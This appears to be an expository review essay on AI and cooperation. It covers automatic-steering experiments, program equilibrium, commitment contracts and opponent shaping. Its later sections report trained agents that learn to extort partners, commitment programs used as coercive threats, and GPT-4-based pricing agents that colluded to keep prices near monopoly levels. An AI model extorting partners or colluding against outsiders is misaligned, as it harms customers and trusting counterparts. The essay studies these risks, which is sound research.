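If c\* is 0.8, each driver earns 2.2 and would have earned more by taking turns. If c\* is 0.3, each driver earns 2.7 with the steering, which is more than they could have earned by cooperating.

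Shirado and colleagues describe the game with automatic steering as a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison is inexact. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. In this game, two drivers who both swerve by hand earn no more than two who both go straight, so the pair can lose only the gain from taking turns.

### Robot cars on a miniature road

The experimenters recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person drove a palm-sized robot car through a web browser, using the view from the car's camera, and played ten rounds with the same partner. The bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end of the road. Players who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds got nothing. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%.

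In the main experiment, 240 people drove one of four kinds of car. The manual car only warned its driver of an obstacle. A second kind also braked automatically, once, at a fixed distance. A third swerved automatically if it got closer still, and a fourth did both. Half of the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", while their cars were facing each other. Both players in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it. The table gives the share of rounds in which players were taking turns:

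| Type of car | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In manual cars without messages, one player gave way and the other did not in 34.6% of rounds. Automatic braking raised that share to 48.6%, while automatic steering cut it to 4.7%. Automatic steering also reduced crashes, which ended 10.7% of rounds in the manual cars.

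To take turns, one player had to swerve early and slowly enough for the other to notice and drive on. Automatic braking helped with this because it slowed the cars and gave people time. Automatic steering interfered with both steps. People drove faster with it, and in at least 96% of cases they had not swerved by the time of the warning. Even a player who swerved first often did so too late to help the other.

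The second step was to return the favour in the next round, which players did more often if they had exchanged messages. Players sent at least one message 42.3% of the time in manual cars, compared with 15.3% in cars with automatic steering. The cars then often passed each other before the recipient could see the message.

Shirado and colleagues also estimated from each drive how much weight the player gave to the partner's interests. The share of purely self-interested drives rose from 13.6% in manual cars to 79.3% with automatic steering. This increase probably overstates the change in people's motives. Players got no credit for automatic swerves, so those who left the swerving to the car counted as self-interested almost by definition.

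When messages were available, players with automatic steering earned 65.4 cents a round, against 55.8 cents in manual cars. They also earned more than the players in other conditions who had managed to take turns, which suggests that the automatic swerve cost less than half as much as swerving by hand. But they lost the practice of reciprocity. Shirado and colleagues say that players in manual cars, who earned 14.7% less, in effect paid that much for the opportunity to reciprocate. The experimenters had assigned them to those cars, though, so the figure doesn't show that anyone would have chosen to pay. A survey after the game gives better evidence that people value reciprocity, because however much they had earned, players were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them.

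It matters less that assistance suspends people's old habits if they can resume them whenever they need to. A supplementary experiment with 60 people tested whether they do. In 15 pairs, the experimenters switched the automatic steering on after five rounds, and players soon stopped giving way. In another 15, they switched it off at the same point and told the players so, but these players kept driving much as before. They did not give way significantly more often than Shirado and colleagues would have expected if the steering had stayed on, and they did not send more messages.

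The harm continued after the assistance ended, at least for the five remaining rounds. But with only 15 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a partial recovery. The players had also never driven manually with each other, so they may simply have needed time to develop a habit.

### Why did people stop taking turns?

Shirado and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Automatic steering changed the payoffs so that going straight was the better choice. It may also have stopped players from seeing the road as a shared problem.

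Cars with both kinds of assistance help test the first explanation. They stopped once, and if the driver kept going, they slowed by 75% and then swerved. An automatic swerve now reduced a player's payoff more than swerving by hand did (c\* > c), so going straight was no longer always best. Without messages, players in these cars gave way about as often as those with automatic braking alone. The braking had cancelled this part of the steering's effect, so whether automatic steering makes people inconsiderate depends on the payoffs.

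Taking turns did not recover in the same way when players could send messages. It stayed at 5.3%, although it would have earned them more than any other pattern. Shirado and colleagues see this as a sign that the automatic steering did more than change the payoffs. They point out that players in these cars often swerved by hand, in reply to the objection that the mental effort of doing so might have made the automatic swerve the better option overall.

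But the payoffs still differed from those in the manual cars. If c\* is 1.5, for example, two drivers who both go straight earn 1.5 each instead of 0. Let p be the chance that the other driver will swerve. Going straight then earns 3p + 1.5(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 2 from swerving when p is above one third. In a manual car, p has to be above two thirds. With both kinds of assistance, players could therefore take the risk of going straight more readily, and had less reason to signal what they were about to do. This could explain the lack of turn-taking even if the way they saw each other had not changed.

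### Supporting a decision or replacing it

Shirado and colleagues conclude from the contrast between braking and steering that reciprocity emerges or collapses depending on whether a machine complements or replaces human agency (people's ability to decide and act for themselves). Automatic braking gives drivers more time to settle who goes first, while automatic steering makes that decision for them. If this conclusion is right, assistance that makes choices for people should weaken reciprocity even when it does its job well, but assistance that leaves choices to them should not.

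Some of the successful systems in other experiments fit this prediction. The link-breaking bots that Shirado and Christakis tested in 2020 offered people a choice about their neighbours, and players could refuse the advice of McKee's social planner. In the driving experiment, however, automatic steering both took over the decision and made a failure to agree almost harmless. Experimenters could separate these effects by leaving the steering to the players but paying them b − c\* when they crash. If people stopped taking turns even then, the cause would be the missing penalty rather than the loss of control over the decision.

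The steering also followed a fixed rule and ignored earlier rounds. A more capable system could remember which car gave way last time and take turns by itself, earning each driver 2.5 in the running example. People would then get the benefits of reciprocity without practising it. Anyone who cares only about results should welcome this, but it would be a loss if the habit fades without use and people still have to deal with each other where no such system is available. The only evidence on whether the habit fades is the small experiment in which the steering was switched off.

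Other features of the design limit what one can infer about real roads. A crash between the miniature cars cost each player only that round's bonus, at most $1.50. Each player also met the same partner ten times, whereas most drivers on a busy road never meet again. Both players always had the same assistance, so the experiment did not test how one driver's assistance affects another driver who has none. It also did not test what people would do if they had to program the car in advance, or if they could hand over a task in which they could gain by cheating.

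### Physical and virtual cars

People might treat each other as obstacles because everything happens on a screen. A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared the robot cars with virtual cars on a simulated road. It tested 240 people in 120 pairs, with and without automatic steering and messages. The two roads looked similar through the camera, and all players knew which kind they were on.

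Without automatic steering, players crashed less often in the physical cars than in the virtual ones, both without messages (11.3% of rounds against 18.7%) and with them (10.7% against 22.7%). Messages also increased reciprocity more in the physical cars, where turn-taking rose from 4.7% to 24.7% of rounds, compared with a rise from 15.3% to 17.3% in the virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any condition, and earnings again went up.

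The players' comments illustrate the change in attitude. One player with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Players who steered physical cars themselves often wrote "we", as in "We took turns staying on the road."

Knowing that the cars were real was thus not enough to preserve reciprocity. The follow-up provides limited independent support, because its results for physical cars are almost the same as those of 2023, and Shirado and colleagues do not say whether the two studies share any sessions. The comparison with virtual cars is new and extends the main finding to a second setting.

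They still recommend automation in factories, public transport and heavy machinery, where safety and speed matter most. Where the relationship between people matters, they advise designers to keep people in control and give them ways to communicate, even ones as simple as a "thank you" button.

### Help with what to say

Shirado's 2025 talk, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, extended the argument beyond driving. He defines AI-powered individualism as a state in which people are unwilling to coordinate but "hybrid actors", each made up of a person and a machine, coordinate successfully. The loss of willingness would be hard to notice because traffic, for example, would keep moving. As a remedy, he proposes "relational AI", designed around the relationship between people instead of each person's wishes.

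Two experiments with language models test this idea. In the first (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025, *Relational AI*), 482 people chatted with a partner who either shared their views or did not, then played a prisoner's dilemma with that partner. Some received suggested messages that matched their own views and style. These widened the gap in cooperation between like-minded pairs and other pairs. Suggestions that took account of whether the partner was like-minded closed the gap by raising cooperation between people who disagreed.

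The second experiment tested whether people stay in touch with those who disagree with them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, had 711 people discuss controversial topics in small online groups in four three-minute rounds. After each round, people could switch groups. One version of the AI assistant drew only on the user's own opinion and was instructed to reinforce that opinion "even if it is divisive". Another also drew on the other members' opinions, and suggested messages that acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

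The relational version made opinions within groups more mixed, lowering the correlation between members' opinions by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. The individual version did not significantly change this correlation compared with groups that had no assistant, although the average opinions of different groups drifted further apart. The harm predicted by the argument about individualism therefore appeared on one measure but not on the main one. The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary writing assistants, because the individual version was instructed to be firm and not to seek compromise.

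These results complicate the distinction between supporting and replacing a decision. With the relational assistant, AI generated 37% of all messages, people wrote fewer messages of their own, and they sent nearly all the suggestions they used without changing a word. The assistant replaced considerable human effort, yet people mixed more. This could still count as support because users decided whether to send each message, but then support would also include cases where people approve whatever the machine proposes. The task the designers gave the assistant seems to matter at least as much as its share of the work. When Huq and colleagues later showed other participants the same advice as a written instruction and let them compose their own messages, the advice had no detectable effect on segregation.

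AI assistance does not always change how much people cooperate. Kosch, Fernandes and colleagues found no significant change in overall cooperation when they gave AI help to only some players in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Agents that exploit trust

Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, is concerned with betrayal, which did not occur in the driving experiment, where people only stopped needing each other. He uses "trust" broadly, to include drivers' confidence at a green light that strangers will stop at the red one. He argues that most people follow such norms voluntarily rather than from fear of punishment, and that a complex society could not function if they no longer did.

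His argument begins with the fact that the world is too complicated for anyone to take everything into account, so people, companies and AI systems all use simplified models to make decisions. Designers often give an AI agent a utility measure, a number for how good each outcome is, and have it choose the action with the highest expected value. If the measure leaves out trustworthiness, the agent will exploit a trusting partner whenever that raises its score. The victim becomes less willing to trust, and may take a long time to recover. Once many agents act this way, people become wary of partners in general. They cooperate less, produce less together, and are less able to deal with dangers such as climate change that require joint action.

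Kuipers proposes including trustworthiness in the measure. In the prisoner's dilemma, he adds 1 to the value of cooperating and subtracts 1 from the value of defecting. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the same change makes giving worth 3 if the other player gives and 0 if they keep, while keeping is worth 2 or −1, so giving is better in both cases. If the adjustment is t in each direction, giving is better when 2t > c, which here means any t above 0.5.

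One can object that this is no longer the same game. Kuipers answers that this is the point, because if the supposedly rational choice leaves everyone worse off, the model has probably left out something important. That is a fair answer for a designer who can decide what an agent values. But the change affects only how the agent ranks the outcomes. An agent that gives to a partner that keeps still loses 1, and an agent without the adjustment could easily exploit a population of agents that have it.

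The argument is also theoretical, and Kuipers does not measure how much such agents have lowered trust. It is not specific to AI either, since he makes the same argument about companies that pursue only profit. He does note that an agent known to exploit its partners will get fewer offers of cooperation, which works against the decline and means exploitation can be a mistake even from a selfish point of view. This holds only if potential partners can recognise such an agent before they deal with it. If they cannot, their safest course is to distrust all agents, including the trustworthy ones.

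## The case for building agents that can commit to cooperate

Kuipers's untrustworthy agents do the most damage when nobody can recognise them in advance. People cannot look inside each other's heads to check whether a promise is sincere, but the owner of a piece of software can publish the rule by which it makes decisions. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* argues that computer systems could be much better than people at showing others how they work, and at making promises that depend on what others do.

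In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how a charity might let an AI system decide how much to give to other charities, and publish the system's source code. Others could then check what the system would do before deciding how to treat it. The published code would serve as a commitment device, something that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. If developers built agents that could commit in this way, two strangers' agents could cooperate in a single donation game, even with no reputation to protect and no prospect of meeting again.

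### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. In the donation game, a player could submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, give. Otherwise, keep.*

If both players submit this program, they earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else earns at most 0, because the other player's program then keeps. So neither player can gain by being the only one to change programs. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and Tennenholtz calls it a program equilibrium when the players are choosing programs. The players are as selfish as before, but each now knows that changing programs will also change what the partner does.

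The idea works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Economists had described the same program as early as 1984. The program compares texts rather than behaviour, so if one player types an extra space, the texts no longer match and both players keep. Two people who wrote their programs independently would therefore almost never cooperate.

### Proving that the partner will give

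In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program that searches for a mathematical proof instead of comparing texts. It gives if it can prove that its partner will give to it, and otherwise keeps. It can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself, and a partner cannot exploit it as long as the program's proof system never proves anything false.

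When two copies meet, each gives only if it can prove that the other will give, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this apparent circle. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both copies give" were provable, each copy would find the proof and give, so the statement would be true. The proof system can derive this implication from the text of the programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both copies give, so both find the proof and give. A real program can only search for proofs up to a certain length, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if the limit is high enough.

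The program has to look for proof that its partner will give. If it instead gives unless it can prove that its partner will keep, which sounds more generous, two copies of it both keep. Löb's theorem applies equally to either action, so the programs end up doing whatever they were trying to prove. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the open question of what happens when the two kinds of program meet. The program that looks for proof of giving keeps, and the more lenient one gives and loses 1. They checked the result in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

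### Copying what the partner would do

Proofs are of little use if the partner is a large neural network, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what the network will do (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). A program could instead simulate its partner's program and copy its action. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision.

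*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple solution. With a small probability e, Oesterheld's bot gives outright. Otherwise, it simulates what its partner's program does against it and copies the result. When two of these bots meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them gives outright, which takes about ten steps on average if e = 0.1. Each bot further up the chain then copies the gift, so both bots always give. Oesterheld compares his bot to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner, except that his bot's earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

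A selfish partner has good reason to give to this bot. Suppose the partner gives with probability p. The bot then gives with probability e + (1 − e)p. The partner receives b whenever the bot gives and pays c whenever it gives itself, so on average it earns

b(e + (1 − e)p) − cp = b·e + p(b(1 − e) − c).

If the expression in the last bracket is positive, the partner earns more the more often it gives. Always giving is a best reply as long as

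e ≤ 1 − c/b,

which is two thirds in the running example (b = 3, c = 1). With e = 0.1, a partner that always gives earns 2 and one that never gives earns 0.3. With e = 0.8, the bot is too generous: a partner that always gives still earns 2, but one that never gives earns 2.4. The condition can also be written as 1 − e ≥ c/b. The bot must check its partner's behaviour with a probability of at least one third, much as tit-for-tat players must have more than a one-third chance of meeting again.

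With e = 0.1, the bot loses a small amount, 0.1 on average, to a partner that never gives. But it needs no agreement about the text of the programs, and it also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved this for three proof-based programs. One of them gives if it can prove that its own gift implies a gift from its partner, which is easy to prove when the partner is a bot that copies.

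Another of the three, PrudentBot, is designed to exploit partners that give unconditionally. It therefore also requires proof that its partner would, with at least some minimum probability, refuse a program that always keeps. If that minimum is 95% and e = 0.1, Oesterheld's bot would refuse such a program only 90% of the time, so it fails the test and PrudentBot keeps. Designers can use quite different methods and still achieve cooperation, but they need to take some account of each other's standards.

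In larger groups, the simulations can multiply. If a bot has to simulate two partners and e = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and their number grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having all the simulations use the same list of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point. The method works best if the players also share this list. If each player uses its own list, the simulations still stop, but two players may disagree about whether a third has cheated, and one may punish it while the other does not.

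### Contracts with side payments

Agents could also commit themselves by agreeing to transfer rewards between them depending on what each one does. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes such a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes what they stand to gain.

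In the donation game, for example, a contract could require a player who keeps to pay the other 1.5. If both keep, the payments cancel out. The payoffs are now as follows, the row player's first:

| | Column player gives | Column player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player gives** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row player keeps** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Giving is now the better choice whatever the other player does (2 instead of 1.5 if the other gives, and 0.5 instead of 0 if the other doesn't). Any payment above c, which is 1 here, has this effect. Both players have a reason to sign, because each can expect 2 with the contract and 0 without it. Unlike a government fine, the payment goes from one player to the other, and nobody has to make it if the contract works.

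Contracts like this can also produce cooperation when the agents have different jobs. Christoffersen and colleagues use a simulated world called Cleanup, where agents earn rewards by eating apples. The apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave the river dirty. Under a contract, an agent that eats apples can pay another for each patch of river cleaned. A contract could instead prescribe everyone's actions, but *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that specifying an action for every situation is burdensome, and that the agents may have to pay for a new contract at every step.

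Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents who plan ahead will always sign a contract that maximises their combined reward in any social dilemma where they can observe everything relevant and write sufficiently detailed contracts. The theorem does not guarantee a fair split, however. The agent that proposes the contract can keep the entire gain by demanding a payment for signing. In the donation game, it could ask for just under 2, leaving itself with almost 4 and its partner with almost nothing. The partner would still do slightly better by accepting.

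The agents in this model also cannot break a contract, because the contract changes their rewards directly. Outside a simulation, someone has to establish what each agent did and collect the payment. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can transfer money automatically, could do part of this job, but only for actions the program can detect. Contracts do appear to suit current agents, since they were among the most effective mechanisms that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on language models in *CoopEval*.

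### Learning that allows for the partner's learning

Many AI agents learn their behaviour by trial and error instead of following a written rule. When two such agents play the donation game repeatedly, they usually learn to keep rather than give. An ordinary learner treats its partner's current behaviour as fixed and looks for the best response to it. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to give after receiving a gift than after a refusal. If another round is certain to follow, giving lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 3r, so giving is worthwhile only if r is above one third. Two untrained agents act more or less at random, so r is close to zero for both, and each learns to stop giving.

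A learner that expects its partner to learn too has a reason to reciprocate. If it makes its own gifts depend strongly enough on the partner's, the partner will get more by giving more, and will learn to do so. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in 2018. When a LOLA agent adjusts its behaviour, it accounts for how the change will affect its partner's next adjustment. Two LOLA agents could learn to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other.

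LOLA has serious limitations. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), it assumes that the agent knows its partner's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates, and considers only the partner's next adjustment. A later method, M-FOS, instead treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a newer method, Advantage Alignment, that can handle more than two agents and complicated environments. It builds a kind of reciprocity into the learning process by adding a term to the agent's ordinary learning signal. The term favours actions that benefit the others if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that harm them if it has gone badly.

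These methods may be more elaborate than necessary. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents at Google by ordinary reinforcement learning to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In half of its games, each agent met another learning agent, and in the other half it met a simple program that reacted to the previous round according to randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody told the agents what kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues traced how this happened in three steps:

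1. An agent that trained only against the simple programs learned to work out during a game what its partner was like, and to adapt to it.
2. A second agent, trained against the first, learned to take advantage of this. It manipulated the first agent into cooperating on unfair terms and took more than half of the joint reward. Game theorists call this extortion.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

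Agents that trained without the simple programs ended in mutual defection. So did agents that were told at the start of each game what kind of partner they faced, because they had no need to find out and adapt. The agents that did come to cooperate did so because their partners could influence them. Information about a partner can hinder cooperation, as it did here, or make it possible, as it does when two programs read each other's code and each makes its own choice depend on what it reads.

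Language models also adapt to what happens in a conversation, so Weis and colleagues expect the method to scale up to them. But their own agents were small networks that played only one game. A company would have little control over which partners its agent meets after training, and an agent that has learned to extort could exploit a more compliant partner.

### What can an agent see of its partner?

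The most obvious objection to program equilibrium is that agents rarely see each other's source code. Oesterheld himself expects this to be usual, and adds that owners may have good reasons to keep their code secret. Trading firms, for example, do not want competitors to know how their algorithms work. Even if a company published a large neural network, another agent could not simply read a rule from its billions of numbers.

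One reply is that agents can cooperate without seeing each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues found that partial information is useless if a player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its partner. The partner then cannot make its choice depend on what the player does, so the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the donation game, this means that both players keep rather than give. Cooperation therefore depends on whether a partner can detect changes that affect behaviour, which may not require the full code. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, programs generally cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

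Agents might be able to cooperate even if all they know about their partners is a single number measuring how similar they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied this setting in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. An agent that cooperates only with sufficiently similar partners gives them a reason to stay similar. This approach could suit language model agents, since many run on the same few models and differ mainly in their instructions.

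Another reply is that a language model doesn't have to be readable itself if it can write a short program that is. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models could understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% of the time when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Newer models are much better at programming, so inability to read code is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

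In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them, saw their opponents' programs, and rewrote their own, ten times in all. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round, then relied more on earlier play. Any cooperation may therefore have come as much from ordinary reciprocity as from being able to see each other's code.

It is harder to be sure that a program will behave in a real game as it does under inspection. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program that can only be tested on sample cases could behave well in those cases and differently in all others. Testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real game. Oesterheld's bot has the same problem because it relies on an accurate simulation of its partner. An agent also needs some assurance that the code it inspected is the code that will run, which depends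 partly on credentials.

These conditions are easiest to meet when short programs run on a shared platform. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which can inspect each other. The conditions are much harder to meet for large models running on their owners' computers.

### Which agreement will they reach?

Even with perfect transparency, cooperation is only one of many stable outcomes. If both players submit a program that always keeps, neither gains by changing their own program, so the original bad outcome remains stable. Tennenholtz proved that an outcome is also stable if it gives each player at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to punish them. In the donation game that amount is 0, since a partner can do nothing worse than keep.

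This result covers some very lopsided deals. For example, two programs might agree that one player always gives and the other gives 60% of the time. The first then earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 on average, and the second earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the first player submits any other program, the second player's program keeps, so the first player is better off accepting. The second player could give as little as one third of the time before the first had nothing to lose by refusing the deal. Game theorists often see such results as good news because they show how much cooperation is possible. Oesterheld has mixed feelings, because they also allow many very bad outcomes, and players may fail to settle on the same one.

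Some evidence suggests that agents would reach the better outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues put eight programs into a simulated population with the same payoffs as the running example, and let those that earned more become more common. Every randomly chosen starting population they tried ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also stable. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of starting populations ended in full cooperation.

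The program that gives only with proof was essential to this. Programs that always gave could survive alongside it, but a population of only those programs could have been exploited. The result depends on which programs the researchers included, and none of the eight was designed to hold out for a larger share. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results were less encouraging when language models wrote the programs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of agents instructed to cooperate honestly was stable, but so was one of agents instructed to deceive.

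Limiting what agents know about each other might also help. Oesterheld notes that there may be fewer stable outcomes when agents have less information, and that in some cases similarity-based cooperation leaves only good ones. Designers could also agree on a standard program in advance, but they would have to settle who gets what as part of that agreement.

### Commitments as threats

An agent that can bind itself to cooperate can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose a player in the donation game submits this program:

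*If the other program always gives, give 40% of the time. Otherwise, keep.*

A partner that sees this program in advance can earn 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 by always giving, and at most 0 by doing anything else. A selfish partner will therefore comply, and the player who made the threat will earn 2.6. The threat works because the program will carry it out even though doing so hurts both players. If both players submit the same threat, neither program satisfies the other's condition, so both players keep and earn nothing. Players who expect others to give in therefore have a reason to commit first, before they know what their partners have done.

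Coercion of this kind is hard to prevent because stable cooperation also relies on threats, so designers cannot remove the ability to punish without also removing what enforces these agreements. Tennenholtz's original program threatens to keep if its partner submits anything else, and the agents that Weis and colleagues trained learned to extort before they learned to cooperate.

However, an agent can commit in advance not to reward unfair demands. Oesterheld suggests that it could stay somewhat cooperative with a greedy partner but hold back enough to make the greed unprofitable. For example, if a partner gives only 40% of the time, the agent could give 75% of the time. The partner would then earn 3 × 0.75 − 0.4 = 1.85, less than the 2 it would get from fair cooperation. The agent would still earn 0.45. A partner that anticipates this response does better by offering a fair deal from the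 start.

This defence deters only those who expect it. If someone still makes the threat above, demanding that the agent always give, the agent's refusal leaves both players with nothing. Whether the ability to commit makes agents more cooperative or more coercive depends on what their designers expect of each other and on who can commit first. The right to reject a contract only partly protects agents. It ensures that they do no worse by signing than by refusing, but a proposer who can commit to harming those who refuse can make refusal much worse.

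Commitments can also harm people who are not party to them, such as a shop's customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses shops that promise to match any competitor's lower price. A shop that cuts its price then wins no business from shops that have made this promise, so charging the monopoly price becomes the best choice for every seller.

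## The case that cooperation between agents can harm everyone else

Shops that promise to match each other's prices are cooperating, but their customers pay more as a result. Those who warn about cooperation between agents argue that whether it is good depends on whom it includes. As agents get better at working together, their owners may gain a great deal while everyone else ends up worse off.

### Downsides in the 2020 agenda

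Dafoe and colleagues, who founded the field, point out that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate but can hurt the people they leave out. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trade with each other, and a more united country can be a greater danger to its rivals. Cooperation also does harm when it replaces useful competition, which rewards effort and brings out information. Societies therefore forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam or a scientific journal's reviewers asking authors to pay for a favourable review.

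Many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands what its partner wants also knows where the partner is vulnerable. To communicate well with partners whose interests differ from its own, an agent has to learn which messages they will believe, which also helps it deceive them. Commitments can support threats as well as promises. Training may make cooperative and coercive skills hard to separate, because groups often learn to cooperate by competing with other groups. Agents trained this way would also learn to compete and coerce.

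Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also think large cooperative groups have historically fared better than small parasitic ones. But this argument requires the gains to be widely shared. If sellers use agents that cooperate with each other while each customer shops alone, the gains go to the sellers.

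### How two sellers can keep prices high

Suppose two shops buy a product for $1 and can sell it for either $3 or $4. If both charge $3, each sells 80 a week and earns $160. If both charge $4, each sells only 60 but earns $180. If one charges $3 and the other $4, the cheaper shop sells 95 and the dearer one 50. The weekly profits in dollars are as follows, the row shop's first:

| | Column shop charges $4 | Column shop charges $3 |
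|---|---|---|
| **Row shop charges $4** | 180, 180 | 150, 190 |
| **Row shop charges $3** | 190, 150 | 160, 160 |

This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, in units of $10. Charging the high price costs a shop $10 and earns its rival $30. When both do it, the shops together gain $40 a week. But customers who still buy pay $120 more in total, and some people no longer buy.

In a single week, each shop would earn more by charging $3. But the shops compete every week, so each can copy the price its rival charged the week before. A shop that cuts its price for one week and then raises it again gains $10 in the first week. In the second week it loses $30, because its rival is now the cheaper shop. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. The cut does not pay if

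30δ > 10, or δ > 1/3.

This is the same threshold as for tit-for-tat between two people, but reciprocity now keeps prices high for people who are not playing.

Simple learning programs can find such strategies without instructions to collude. In Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, a program keeps an estimate of how much each possible price will earn in each situation, such as "both of us charged $4 last week". After every period it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

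new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The number α sets how fast the program learns. At first the program mostly tries prices at random, and later it increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. Because each estimate includes later profits, a price cut that sets off retaliation gets a low estimate even if it was profitable at the time.

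In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of pricing programs compete in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. The programs could not communicate and remembered only the last period's prices. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. If one program cut its price, the other temporarily punished it, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

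High prices alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues tested this by taking away the programs' memory or making them care less about future profits, because retaliation depends on both. Programs with no memory cannot punish a price cut, and they charged nearly competitive prices. Short-sighted programs did the same. When δ, the weight given to future profits, fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. Substantial collusion continued with three or four sellers, although it weakened as their number grew. The main reason to doubt the result's practical importance was that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

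German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In an earlier working-paper version, they estimated that the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. If the software had only helped stations predict demand or control costs, monopolists and single adopters should have gained too. Collusion fits the pattern better, although this conclusion depends on the researchers having identified the adopters correctly.

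### Sellers that use language models

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4, now an old model, set prices for 300 periods. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a machine.

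The agents charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions that the researchers tried. In one set, the researchers repeatedly told the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents with the first set charged more, and their combined profits were close to those of a monopolist.

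The agents also wrote plans for their own later use, and in some of these they warned against starting a price war. To test whether the warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's plans with one such warning. The agent then charged substantially more. In later tests, the main results also held for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the two sellers used different kinds of agent.

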